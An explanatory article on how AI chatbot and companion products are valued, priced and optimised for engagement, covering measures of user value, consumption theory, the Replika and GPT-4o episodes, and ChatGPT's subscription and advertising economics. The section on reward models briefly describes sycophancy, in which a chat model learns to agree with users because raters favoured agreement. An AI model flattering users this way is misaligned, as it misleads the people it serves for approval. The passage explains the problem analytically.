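# Engagement optimisation and the value of AI products to users

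## What AI products sell and six ways to measure their value

In the technology industry, engagement means the observable use of a product, measured by the days a person opens it, the messages they send and the minutes they spend. Engagement optimisation means choosing or training a system to raise those numbers. The practice developed alongside websites and social media, and companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) to the public now track the same numbers for chatbots. Whether people get more value from a product when they use it more depends on what value means, and economists, psychologists and product teams measure it in at least six ways.

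### Three kinds of product

General assistants are chatbots that answer questions, draft text, write code and carry out tasks on request. The largest are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. AI companions, such as Replika and Character.AI, are chatbots that companies offer, or people mainly use, for friendship, romance or emotional support. The two differ more in use than in technology, since anyone can confide in a general assistant. AI-ranked feeds, such as those on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, use models to predict how each user will react to each available post or video, and put the items with the strongest predicted reaction first. Feeds are older, so researchers have had longer to study them, and they ran the most direct tests of engagement ranking on feeds.

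More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week and over 100 million of them pay for it, according to figures OpenAI gave journalists, which DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* relayed from Bloomberg in December 2026. Gemini has 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) specifies that these are monthly users. The two counts are not directly comparable, because someone who opens an app once in October counts as a monthly user for October but as a weekly user in only one week that month.

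*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter used them daily. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that 42% of adults use them to search for information, 25% for fun, 20% for medical advice, 10% for emotional support and 4% for companionship. Among employed adults, 38% use them for tasks at work. One in five adults under 30 use them for emotional support, twice the share among all adults (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*).

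Message logs give a different view because they count messages rather than people. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to categorise about a million messages from ChatGPT's consumer plans. By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier. Nearly 80% of usage was for practical guidance, information-seeking or writing, and those three categories still led in mid-2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role play for 0.4%.

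How much people use AI for company is therefore hard to measure. The 1.9% share comes to about 50 million messages a day at the June 2025 volume of some 2.6 billion, and it leaves out dedicated companion apps. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants and found that between 28% and 38%, depending on age, used AI for companionship. Pew's 4% of all adults is roughly 8% of chatbot users, so the two surveys differ about fourfold. Recruitment and wording probably explain much of the gap, since Zou recruited through Prolific, an online panel whose members are paid to take surveys, and asked about companionship as one of six categories of task. Pew's figure is the safer estimate of how common the habit is, because its sample represents the whole adult population.

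### Six measures

The table defines each measure of value in a sentence and gives the people in a position to observe it.

| Measure | Definition | Who observes it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Price paid | The money a user hands over for the product. | The company, at each payment. |
| Consumer surplus | The value a user gets from the product beyond the price paid. | Nobody directly; economists estimate it from surveys and choice experiments. |
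| Engagement | How much a person observably uses the product. | The company, within seconds, for every user. |
| Momentary rating | A user's approval of one reply or one item, on the spot. | The company, whenever a user bothers to rate. |
| Stated preference | What a user reports wanting when someone asks. | Whoever runs the survey, at the time of asking. |
| Well-being | How a user's life goes over weeks or longer, in mood, health and relationships. | The user, now and then a researcher, and the company almost never. |

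These measures can differ widely for the same user. Dana, an invented user, talks to a general assistant in bed every night for an hour or more, mostly about her day. She is on the free plan, so the first measure, the price she pays, is zero. By OpenAI's figures, only about one ChatGPT user in twelve pays. (Zou found 32% on a paid plan, but among Americans on an online panel, and an employer or school had bought some of those plans.) Dana may still bring in money. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) describes a free tier supported by advertising, with ad revenue running at $1 billion a year.

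Suppose Dana would pay up to $15 a month to keep the assistant. Economists call this her willingness to pay, and subtracting the price gives her consumer surplus, which is the full $15 while the assistant is free. If the company began to charge $10, the price measure would rise from zero to $10 and her surplus would fall to $5, although the assistant had not changed. Price is therefore a poor guide to what a product is worth to its users, and no guide for free products. Surplus is a better measure, but willingness to pay depends on income. If Dana were richer, her measured surplus would be higher even if her evenings and her feelings about them were the same. Economists can also ask for the smallest payment she would accept to go without the assistant.

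Dana scores very high on engagement. Chatterji and colleagues report that ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, an average of fewer than four a day each. Dana sends forty a night. She also clicks the thumbs-up often, and her momentary ratings are excellent. Even if she never clicked, the company could estimate her satisfaction from her conversations, as Chatterji and colleagues did with a classifier they used alongside direct feedback from users.

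Then someone asks her how much she would like to use the assistant, and she says half as much as she does now. This is her stated preference, which her usage logs don't record. Her well-being is harder to measure. She may be sleeping badly and have stopped phoning her sister, or the assistant may be making her evenings less lonely. Finding out would require questioning her repeatedly over weeks and estimating how those weeks would have gone without the assistant. Asking people to judge the effect themselves is a partial substitute, because they can be wrong about what is causing how they feel. When Pew did this, three in ten American adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it, while the most common answer for happiness and relationships was neither.

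A company could run such studies, and some collect more than usage data. OpenAI says it tracked measures of "trust, relevance, and overall experience" as it introduced advertising, though it gives no numbers for them. But companies can measure engagement immediately for every user at no extra cost, so it is tempting to use it in place of other measures. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day than they did at the start and have tried twice as many kinds of task. The company presents these trends as showing "how AI is benefiting a large swath of humanity". That is probably right for someone who has learned to do her accounts with ChatGPT, but Dana's use would raise the same average.

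### Revealed, stated and considered preference

Inferring benefit from use relies on revealed preference, an idea with a long history in economics. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person does. Dana opened the assistant when she could have read a novel, so the observer infers that she preferred the assistant. The argument for this method is that people give up an alternative when they act, but not when they merely state a preference. People also like to give answers that make them look good, and they misremember their habits. Chatterji and colleagues cite likely bias in self-reports as a reason for counting messages instead of relying on surveys.

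The inference assumes, however, that the person knew what they were choosing between, and that the choice expressed what they wanted and not a habit or a default. The first assumption looks weak for privacy. More than 80% of Zou's respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations, yet only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection. About 60% did not know whether their assistant's maker trains on their conversations, and people can hardly act on a policy they don't know about. Those who did know had adopted more protective tools, and knowing was associated with a larger difference in adoption than a full point of concern on a five-point scale. This is a correlation, and people who intend to protect themselves may look up the policy for that reason. Even so, it would be hasty to conclude from behaviour alone that the respondents do not really care about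 privacy.

A stated preference is one that a person reports when asked. This includes a choice between two hypothetical subscription plans with dollar prices, because no money changes hands. Zou therefore classes the dollar values from that survey's choice experiment as stated preferences, not market prices. Stated preferences can reveal things that behaviour cannot, such as a wish to use a product less or a wish for a version that nobody sells. But people may never act on the preferences they state, such as a wish to read more poetry.

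When people's behaviour conflicts with what they say they want, either may be the better guide. Dana's nightly use may be a lapse that she regrets, or her Sunday answer may be a conventional disapproval of screens that she would drop on reflection. Her considered preference, meaning what she wants after thinking it over and experiencing the result, would settle the question. If she held herself to half an hour a night for a month and was glad of it, the Sunday answer was the better guide. If she missed the longer conversations and could say what she had got from them, her behaviour was. Considered preference can't be measured directly, so it is closer to a standard for judging the other evidence about what people want than to a seventh measure. Researchers can only approximate it, for instance by letting people try both options before they choose.

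### How measures shape products

A measure starts to affect users once a company uses it to make decisions. Companies usually do this with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares what they do. OpenAI's finding that people send more messages after six months could have many causes, including better models, the time of year and habit. Random assignment separates the effect of a product change from other causes like these. Suppose a company wants to know whether its assistant should end each reply with a follow-up question. It gives a million users version A, the current assistant, and another million version B, which adds the question. If the first group averages 12.0 messages a day and the second 12.6, the company can conclude that the question caused the extra 5%, because chance is a very unlikely explanation in groups that large and there is no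 other systematic difference between them.

That answer is trustworthy, but only for the outcome the company logged. Users may have enjoyed the longer conversations or found it harder to get away. The company could just as validly compare the two groups on a survey question or a well-being scale. But if one user in a hundred answers the survey, the sample shrinks a hundredfold, and the smallest difference the test can reliably detect grows about tenfold relative to the spread of the answers. The users who answer may also differ from those who don't. The experiment will therefore clearly show a small gain in messages but miss a small loss in satisfaction or sleep measured by survey.

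Developers use ratings at an earlier stage, when they train the model. Chatterji and colleagues describe a chatbot as a model trained to maximise the "quality" of its responses (the quotation marks are theirs), and what "quality" means in practice depends on how developers measure it. The model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. A second stage teaches it to give good responses. In one common method, people compare two responses to the same message and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks by giving every response a score. In the standard form, the predicted chance that people prefer response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's, so equal scores mean even odds and a lead of one point means about 73%. The developers then adjust the chat model over many rounds so that its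 responses earn higher scores. They use the reward model because it can grade millions of responses that no person reads, but its scores also reflect whatever swayed the original raters. If the raters tended to prefer replies that agreed with them, the chat model learns to agree, a fault that researchers call sycophancy.

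## Experience as the thing being sold

A person who pays for a concert is buying only an experience. Much of what AI companies sell is similar. Dana, for example, talks to her assistant in bed every night without completing any task. Marketing scholars and sociologists studied purchases of this kind long before chatbots, and they disagree about where the pleasure comes from and how much of it a seller can supply.

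### Feeling, fantasy and the staged event

Until the early 1980s, most consumer research described a buyer who gathers information, compares features and picks the best option. The marketing scholars Morris Holbrook and Elizabeth Hirschman argued in *The Experiential Aspects of Consumption* (1982) that this doesn't explain why people buy novels or go to plays. In their view, people also consume for fantasy, feeling and fun, and the value arises during use, in the person's own response. Two listeners can therefore get different things from the same record, and each spends time on it as well as money. Colbert, in *Evolution of the Literature on Experiential Marketing*, describes the change as a move from *homo economicus* to a human being who wants to feel and enjoy. The main objection is that saying people seek pleasure doesn't explain what gives it to them. *Pleasure principles* (2012), a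 review of the research, found that the sources of pleasure were still poorly understood. An AI company can likewise know that users return every night without knowing why.

The sociologist Campbell (1987) argued that much of the pleasure of buying comes before the purchase. In his account, people in eighteenth-century England took up daydreaming as a habit, along with novels and romantic love, and began to daydream about new products. A daydream can leave out the tedious parts of a product, so the real thing disappoints even when it is enjoyable. Campbell calls the fulfilment of desire "a necessarily disillusioning experience" in a passage reproduced in *Disillusionment of Modern Hedonism* (2010), and he adds that skilled daydreamers are disappointed most. The buyer then starts to want something they haven't tried yet. This resembles the gap that psychologists measure between wanting and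 liking, but Campbell inferred it from cultural history. The theory is hard to test because daydreams leave little trace, and people buy many things, such as electricity, without daydreaming about them. It fits the excitement before a new model's release better than it fits a companion app, where the user can steer the fantasy while it is happening, so the product may fall less far short of the daydream.

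Schulze (1992), in *Die Erlebnisgesellschaft* ("The Experience Society"), applied the idea to a whole way of life. He claimed that life in 1980s West Germany had become an experience project. His main evidence was a representative survey of 1,014 people in the Nuremberg area, according to Lernhelfer's *Erlebnisgesellschaft in der Diskussion*. He argued that once people have enough, and shops stock many adequate versions of each product, people choose by how they expect to feel rather than by usefulness. They also arrange their circumstances to produce the inner state they want. They often guess wrong, because the same concert can delight someone one week and bore them the next, so they take their cues from people of similar age and education. One objection is that Schulze studied one city in a rich country at a prosperous time, and people who run short of money before the end of the month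 still choose by price.

In *Welcome to the Experience Economy*, the business consultants Pine and Gilmore (1998) argue that competition pushes sellers of goods and services towards selling on price alone, and that a company can escape this by staging memorable events. For a birthday cake, for example, the ingredients cost a few dimes, a packet mix a dollar or two, and a bakery cake $10 to $15, but parents in the 1990s paid $100 or more for a company to stage the entire party. A café in Israel went further, serving empty plates and mugs and charging guests $3 on weekdays and $6 at weekends for each other's company.

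Pine and Gilmore also say that a company sells experiences only if it charges admission. A subscription to a companion app roughly meets this strict test, but a free chatbot funded by advertising does not, however much its users enjoy it. Their case rests on anecdotes, which weakens it, and some of their examples were already in trouble. They report that two theme-restaurant chains, the Rainforest Cafe and Planet Hollywood, were struggling because guests found nothing new on a second visit.

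In one of their stories, taken from the television comedy *Taxi*, a driver serves sandwiches and sings Sinatra, and a passenger enjoys it so much that he asks to go round the block again. He happily pays more for a slower journey, but a log of minutes in the cab would look the same if the driver had got lost. Convene's *The Rise of the Experience Economy* notes that the pair's book on the subject later carried the subtitle "Competing for Customer Time, Attention, and Money". A company that competes for time has to know whether customers stay longer because they enjoy the product or because it is slow to give them what they came for.

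### Who produces the feeling

For *The Managed Heart* (1983), the sociologist Arlie Hochschild studied how flight attendants at Delta Air Lines made customers feel welcome, work she called emotional labour. She argued that employers buy their workers' feelings along with their time. Some attendants put on a smile, which she called surface acting. Others used deep acting, trying to produce the feeling itself, for instance by imagining the cabin as their own living room. She thought that doing this for a wage could estrange people from their own emotions. Sharon Bolton and Carol Boyd, among others, later replied that cabin crew keep more control than this suggests, and are sometimes kind to passengers because they want to be.

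A companion chatbot supplies warmth without a worker having to summon it for each customer. This removes the emotional strain on workers that Hochschild worried about, at least during the conversation. Unlike a flight attendant, whose shift ends, the chatbot can respond just as patiently at any hour, and the company pays only for computing.

In *Emotions as Commodities* (2018), a collection she edited, the sociologist Eva Illouz argues that companies sell emotional states as such, and that producers and consumers make them together. For example, guests at a beach resort help produce the relaxation they are buying, and self-help readers have to practise to become calmer or more confident. One objection is that the category is too wide, since almost any purchase can change someone's mood. Another is that a company can provide only an occasion for a feeling, not the feeling itself. This second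 point is a problem with companion apps, because users may believe they have a relationship when they have bought access to software that the company can alter.

### What a buyer can find out

Economists sort products by when a buyer can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can judge before paying, from experience goods, which they can judge only by using them. A dress that shoppers can try on in the shop is a search good, while tinned tuna, Nelson's example, is an experience good. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge at reasonable cost even after using them. A patient whose surgeon has removed an appendix feels the same whether or not the appendix was diseased. Strictly, the labels apply to qualities more than to whole products, and most AI products have qualities of all three kinds.

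| Product | Clear before buying | Clear after some use | Hard to judge even then |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutor | Price, subjects covered | Whether the explanations make sense | How much the student learned because of it |
| Coding assistant | Price, programming languages supported | Whether the code runs | Hidden security flaws, the cost of maintaining the code |
| AI companion | Price, choice of voices and characters | Whether the conversations are enjoyable | Effects on mood, sleep and other relationships |

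A coding assistant is mainly an experience good. A programmer can give it a real task, run the result and form a fair opinion within a day or two. For someone who can't read code, it is closer to a credence good, because a program can appear to work perfectly and still expose customers' passwords.

A tutor is largely a credence good for everyone. Students know whether a lesson was clear, but they can retain little from a clear lesson, and they can't tell from a good exam result what they would have scored with a textbook. A companion is an experience good over an evening but a credence good over a year. Dana knows by midnight whether she enjoyed talking to it, but she can't easily know whether she would otherwise have phoned her sister.

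How companies sell depends on these differences. For a search good, an advertisement can state facts that the shopper will check. Nelson argued in a later paper that, for an experience good, an advertisement's claims matter less than the money spent on it, because heavy spending only makes sense if customers come back. A free tier works better still, since it lets people inspect an experience good before they pay. But a trial shows only what users can notice while it lasts, so it will favour a tutor that feels clear over one that teaches more, if the two differ.

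Buyers of credence goods have to trust someone, and Darby and Karni were concerned with sellers, such as car mechanics, who both diagnose the problem and sell the repair. An AI tutor is in a similar position when it tests a student, reports that she is improving and recommends more sessions. Reputation restrains cheating somewhat, but least when customers never discover the fault and so never complain to others.

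*Valuing the Unique* (2010), by the sociologist Lucien Karpik, describes a further difficulty. Some goods, such as novels, fine wines and good lawyers, have many qualities that no common scale can rank, and buyers are unsure of those qualities when they choose. Karpik calls these goods singularities. Buyers rely on other people's judgement, which they get from friends, critics, labels and rankings. An AI companion fits this description well, since one user wants wit and another wants patience, and neither can say how much wit is worth how much patience. General assistants partly fit. This is why benchmark scores, leaderboards and app-store stars matter so much in selling AI. People who can't compare the products themselves can use a single number instead. Buyers would face this difficulty even if Karpik's category had no clear boundary, which is one objection to his account, since nearly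 every product is unusual in some way and people do compare novels. A ranking measures what its makers chose to measure, and a buyer who can't judge the product can't judge that choice very well either.

### Is the experience all that matters?

A companion's conversations may feel good even though there is no friend on the other end. The standard test of whether that matters comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) asks readers to imagine floating in a tank with electrodes on their brains while they "think and feel" they are writing a great novel or making a friend. The machine can supply any experience they like. In a 1989 version, it runs for life and users forget that they plugged in. If a life is only as good as it feels from the inside, everyone should plug in, but most people refuse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience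 Machine* reports refusal rates of 84% in one study and 71% in another. It explains that philosophers long treated the result as a decisive argument against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse.

What most people prefer isn't automatically good for them, so the argument works only if the best explanation of the refusals is that contact with reality has value in itself. There are other explanations. About a third of those who refused in the first study gave reasons that the story rules out, such as a worry that the machine would malfunction. People also tend to prefer whatever they already have (status quo bias), which in Nozick's story is reality.

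The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the starting point. He told students to imagine that their whole life so far had been a simulation, and asked whether they wanted to unplug. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, compares one of the results with his own. Only 3 of De Brigard's 24 students chose reality when it meant life in a maximum-security prison, whereas 66 of 79 chose it in Weijers's test of Nozick's original story.

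That comparison exaggerates the effect, since few people would choose prison whatever the alternative. It shows only that people won't accept just any life because it is real, which is a weaker point. In a less loaded version, which stressed how unfamiliar the real life would be, 59% preferred to stay in the simulation. Another philosopher, Basil Smith, told a similar story to a more varied group, and 71% preferred to stay. He also objected that leaving the simulation means losing all of one's relationships, which entering Nozick's machine doesn't involve in the same way. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still holds that status quo bias and aversion to risk may explain much of the original refusal to enter the machine.

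Weijers tried to remove the biases one by one. His final story concerns a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in the machine and half outside it, so that neither is the status quo. A little over four in ten people still chose reality, 40 percentage points fewer than for Nozick's version. About 12 points of the drop came from balancing the status quo, 12 from choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 16 from cutting irrelevant details. Weijers concludes that the fairer story gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experience matters. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (Löhr, 2018) suggests that training in philosophy doesn't remove the biases.

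So a company can't assume that its users want only pleasant experience, and a critic can't assume that users of AI companions are missing what matters most. The thought experiment also matches the products poorly, because Dana knows she is talking to software, she can put the phone down, and her sister still exists. The reversed versions are more useful here because they suggest that people become attached to the life they have, simulated or not, and will resist someone taking it away, as two companies have since come close to doing.

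### Replika in 2023

On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company tightened its age checks and removed erotic role play, a paid feature, for all users everywhere. Companions that had flirted the day before now replied "let's change the subject". On 24 March the company let users who had joined before February return to the old version. Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, wrote to users that the only way to make up for the loss was to give them their partners back exactly as they had been.

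De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) studied the episode in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. They first asked 101 users to rate their relationships for closeness, support and satisfaction. The users rated Replika above a close friend and below a close family member. Another 120 users imagined losing various things permanently and rated how much they would mourn each on a 100-point scale. A pet scored 75, Replika 64 and a favourite brand 47. Both groups were recruited from Replika forums, so the results describe devoted users rather than typical ones.

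To study the update itself, the researchers analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The negative share rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it had fallen slightly over the same weeks of 2022. Mentions of refunds went from 3 to 321. Posts with words suggesting mental health trouble went from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. That last count is an imperfect measure of distress. When the researchers read 100 posts related to serious mental health effects, only 34 explicitly described a struggle, though 32 of those linked it to the change in Replika. The update probably caused the anger and sadness, since the mood reversed so suddenly. The posts don't show how many users felt this way, because people who didn't mind had little reason to post.

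Experiments with users of various companion apps helped to show what had upset people. In one, 320 users imagined an update. Those told that their companion had turned cold towards them scored 51 for mourning, or 39 if they could switch back. Those told that nothing had changed scored 8, or 16 if the company offered to restore the old version, perhaps because the offer made them suspicious. In another experiment, the imagined update let the companion talk to over 8,000 people at once and be in love with more than 600 of them. Participants agreed that the app had become more capable, yet their mourning score was 40, compared with 21 for a plain upgrade in language skill and 14 for no change. The scenarios were imaginary, so the exact scores matter less than the pattern, which is that an update can improve a product by the developer's measure while worsening what the customer values.

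### GPT-4o in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's GPT-4o was a general-use model, not a companion product. It had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025, and most users lost access to it at once. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

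*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests reading the protest as grief over an attachment rather than a rational judgement that the new model was less capable. The posts only partly fit this reading. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) coded 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, with 6% doing both. One user wrote of a companion built on the model, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A creative professional called the model's removal without notice a huge blow to business. In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a Japanese user reports crying all morning, while an English-speaking user complains that the new model contradicts itself.

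Many people objected to how OpenAI made the change as well as to the change itself. In Lai's sample, 28% of posts that mentioned losing a choice also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and found a similar mixture. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style and the quality of its answers, and 29% users' rights. Of the posts that made a demand, 46% asked OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% asked for the model back. Only 2% of all posts with usable text were mainly about finding an alternative.

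Neither study can show what ChatGPT's users as a whole thought. Lai drew on posts from 381 accounts and Wu on posts from 6,270, all under a protest slogan. Wu used a language model to sort the posts and has so far checked only the coding of reasons, on a sample of 200. But both studies found attachment, practical dependence and anger about lost choice in the posts.

OpenAI had listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's advances over GPT-4o, as Wu notes. Some users therefore mourned something close to what the company had meant to reduce. In its retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". It said that newer models now offered better personality and more control over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

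That figure is a revealed preference, so it depends on what people were able to choose. After August 2025, only paying subscribers could select GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). If the 0.1% refers to all users, and about one in twelve pays, the share among people who had the option was nearer 1.2%. From September 2025, ChatGPT could also move sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, even when a subscriber had picked GPT-4o. Most subscribers had still clearly switched to other models. But a count of users doesn't measure how much GPT-4o was worth to the people who kept using it, and 0.1% is 100,000 people for every hundred million daily users.

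## How AI products are priced and what each pricing model rewards

About eleven in twelve ChatGPT users pay nothing, and since February 2026 OpenAI has shown advertisements to many of them. A company's pricing model determines whether it makes or loses money on each additional message, and so whether it has a financial reason to want users to send more.

### What AI products cost

ChatGPT has six plans for individuals. In January 2026 OpenAI brought Go to the United States at $8, below the existing $20 Plus plan. *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists the Pro prices.

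| Plan | US price per month | Ads | What the plan offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Yes | Limited messages, uploads and images |
| Go | $8 | Yes | Ten times the free allowance, longer memory |
| Plus | $20 | No | Models for deeper reasoning |
| Pro 100 | $100 | No | The most capable models, more use |
| Pro 200 | $200 | No | More use than Pro 100 |
| Pro 500 | $500 | No | The most use, and the fastest models |

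OpenAI settled on $20 a month quickly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Bloomberg in January 2025 that the company had tested $20 and $42 around the end of 2022, that people found $42 a little too much, and that nobody had done a rigorous pricing study. Nick Turley, who led the ChatGPT product, has described posting a survey on Discord with four questions devised by the Dutch economist Peter van Westendorp. Respondents give the prices at which they would consider a product a bargain, expensive but worth considering, too expensive to consider, and so cheap that they would doubt its quality. The answers give a range of acceptable prices, but they don't show how much people will use the product or what serving them will cost. Anthropic and Google later charged about the same for their basic plans. In 2025, Anthropic added plans at $100 and $200, and Google added one at $250.

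Software developers usually pay by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. GPT-5, for example, launched in August 2025 at $1.25 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. The company earns more from a longer answer, but the developer sees the bill and can switch to a cheaper model.

A few companies charge by outcome. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, introduced an AI agent called Fin in 2023 at 99 cents for each conversation it resolved. A longer conversation raises Intercom's costs but not its revenue. But Intercom has counted a conversation as resolved when the customer either confirms that the answer worked or leaves without asking for more help, and some of those who leave have given up.

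Companion apps tend to combine a subscription with smaller purchases. Character.AI introduced a $9.99 monthly plan in 2023, and Replika has sold virtual gems that users spend on clothes and furniture for their companions. Replika also charged for erotic role play, which it removed in 2023. A company that charges for these features has a reason to encourage attachment, even in users who send few messages.

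### Versioning

Selling graded versions of a product, which economists call versioning, lets a company charge more to the people who value the product more, without having to know who they are. Suppose three casual users would each pay $10 for a full assistant or $8 for a limited one, and a consultant would pay $30 for the full assistant or $12 for the limited one. If the company sells only the full version, it does best by charging everyone $10, which brings in $40. If it sells the limited version at $8 and the full one at just under $26, the casual users buy the first and the consultant buys the second, for a total of nearly $50. If the company charged $30 for the full version, the consultant would buy the limited one instead, because it is worth $4 more to her than its price, while the full one would be worth exactly its price.

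A company could charge a customer more for the full version of an AI product if it made the limited version worse for her, perhaps by removing spreadsheet uploads that casual users never use. The French engineer Jules Dupuit described the same tactic in 1849, arguing that railways left the roofs off third-class carriages to deter passengers who could afford second class, not to save the price of a roof. Limits on AI plans are partly different, since longer memory and deeper reasoning cost money to run. Customers can't easily tell which limits save computing and which are there to make the next plan look better.

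ChatGPT users can pay to avoid ads. People on the free plan can also turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day.

### What one more message is worth

Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month, each message costs the company 1 cent in computing, and each message from a free user brings in 1.5 cents from advertisers. With these invented numbers, each additional message reduces the company's profit from a subscriber by 1 cent and increases its profit from a free user by half a cent.

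| Messages per month | Monthly profit, $20 subscription | Monthly profit, advertising |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | $15 | $2.50 |
| 1,200 | $8 | $6 |
| 2,000 | $0 | $10 |
| 3,000 | −$10 | $15 |

Each extra message costs the company a cent under the subscription and earns it half a cent under advertising. Dana sends forty messages a night, or 1,200 a month. If she halved her use, as she says she would like to, the company would make $6 a month more from her under the subscription but $3 less under advertising.

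Flat fees have lost money in practice. In January 2025 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was losing money on its $200 plan because subscribers used it much more than the company had expected. But a subscription business still has a reason to encourage use, because frequent users are more likely to renew. If a company makes $15 a month from someone who sends 500 messages a month, and she cancels after four months, it makes $60 in total. If it makes only $8 a month from a heavier user who stays for a year, it makes $96.

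A company that charges a flat fee profits most from customers who keep paying but rarely use the product. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier found that members on a monthly contract of more than $70 went to the gym 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid over $17 a visit when they could have bought a pass at $10 a visit. A chatbot company can likewise profit from subscribers who forget to cancel. The flat fee gives it a reason to keep people subscribed, which it can do by making the chatbot useful, but little reason to make any one conversation longer.

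In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, and expects people it has helped to subscribe. These priorities are what one would expect of a subscription business, but return visits are still a form of engagement.

Conversations also have some value as data, because a company can use them to improve later models. This makes a heavy user less of a loss than the table suggests, although outsiders can't say by how much.

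Usage limits cap the losses more directly. If the $20 plan in the example stopped at 2,000 messages, no subscriber could cost more than she paid. Changing a limit also works like changing the price. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would halve usage on its $200 plan from 30 October while keeping the price the same, and said the lower allowance reflected "our increasingly efficient models" (Constantin, 2026, *'A new renaissance of creativity'*). For a subscriber who used the full allowance, each unit of work would have cost twice as much. After complaints, OpenAI reversed course and doubled the limits on all its Pro plans (McNeal, 2026, *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*).

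Cheaper plans have limits too. TechRadar's *'I'm already down 25% in seven minutes!'* takes its title from a complaint about new limits on Plus. Such limits can also frustrate people who are getting a lot done, so they are a poor way to protect people from using a product more than they want to.

### How ads get into ChatGPT

Altman said in 2024 that he found advertising in AI chatbots "uniquely unsettling" and saw it as "a last resort" (cited in Localogy's *Ads Arrive in ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026 to logged-in American adults on the Free and Go plans. By October the programme covered 89 countries.

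According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), OpenAI's advertising software finds ads that might match a user's ChatGPT conversation by turning the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning. A language model then interprets the chat and selects candidates, and further checks remove ads that are irrelevant, break the rules or come from advertisers who have used up their budgets. If the user allows personalisation, the software can also use past chats and past interactions with ads.

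The remaining ads go into what OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* calls a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". Such an auction usually multiplies each advertiser's bid by a relevance score, and the highest result wins. Suppose a meal-kit company bids $5 a click with a relevance of 0.4, giving 2.0, and a grocer bids $3 with a relevance of 0.9, giving 2.7. The grocer wins despite its lower bid and pays about $2.22 a click (2.0 divided by 0.9), which is only what it needed to beat the meal-kit company. The labelled ad appears below the answer, and the advertiser receives total views and clicks, but not the conversation.

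OpenAI runs this software separately from the model that writes the answer. This makes it harder for an advertiser to buy a favourable reply, but OpenAI could still train the chat model for engagement.

Advertisers can pay by the view or by the click, and OpenAI suggests a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click. One $3 click for every 200 messages would give the 1.5 cents a message in the example. But someone choosing a laptop may click an ad once every five messages, whereas Dana could talk about her day for a month without clicking on one. Paying by the click therefore rewards conversations about shopping more than long conversations.

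Actual advertising revenue is also far lower than in the example. At the end of August 2026, ChatGPT's ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. More than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week, so that was less than a dollar per user per year. Even at the June 2025 volume of 2.6 billion messages a day, it was about a tenth of a cent per message. These averages will probably rise, since many countries had no ads yet. OpenAI's total revenue in 2025 was $20 billion, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*.

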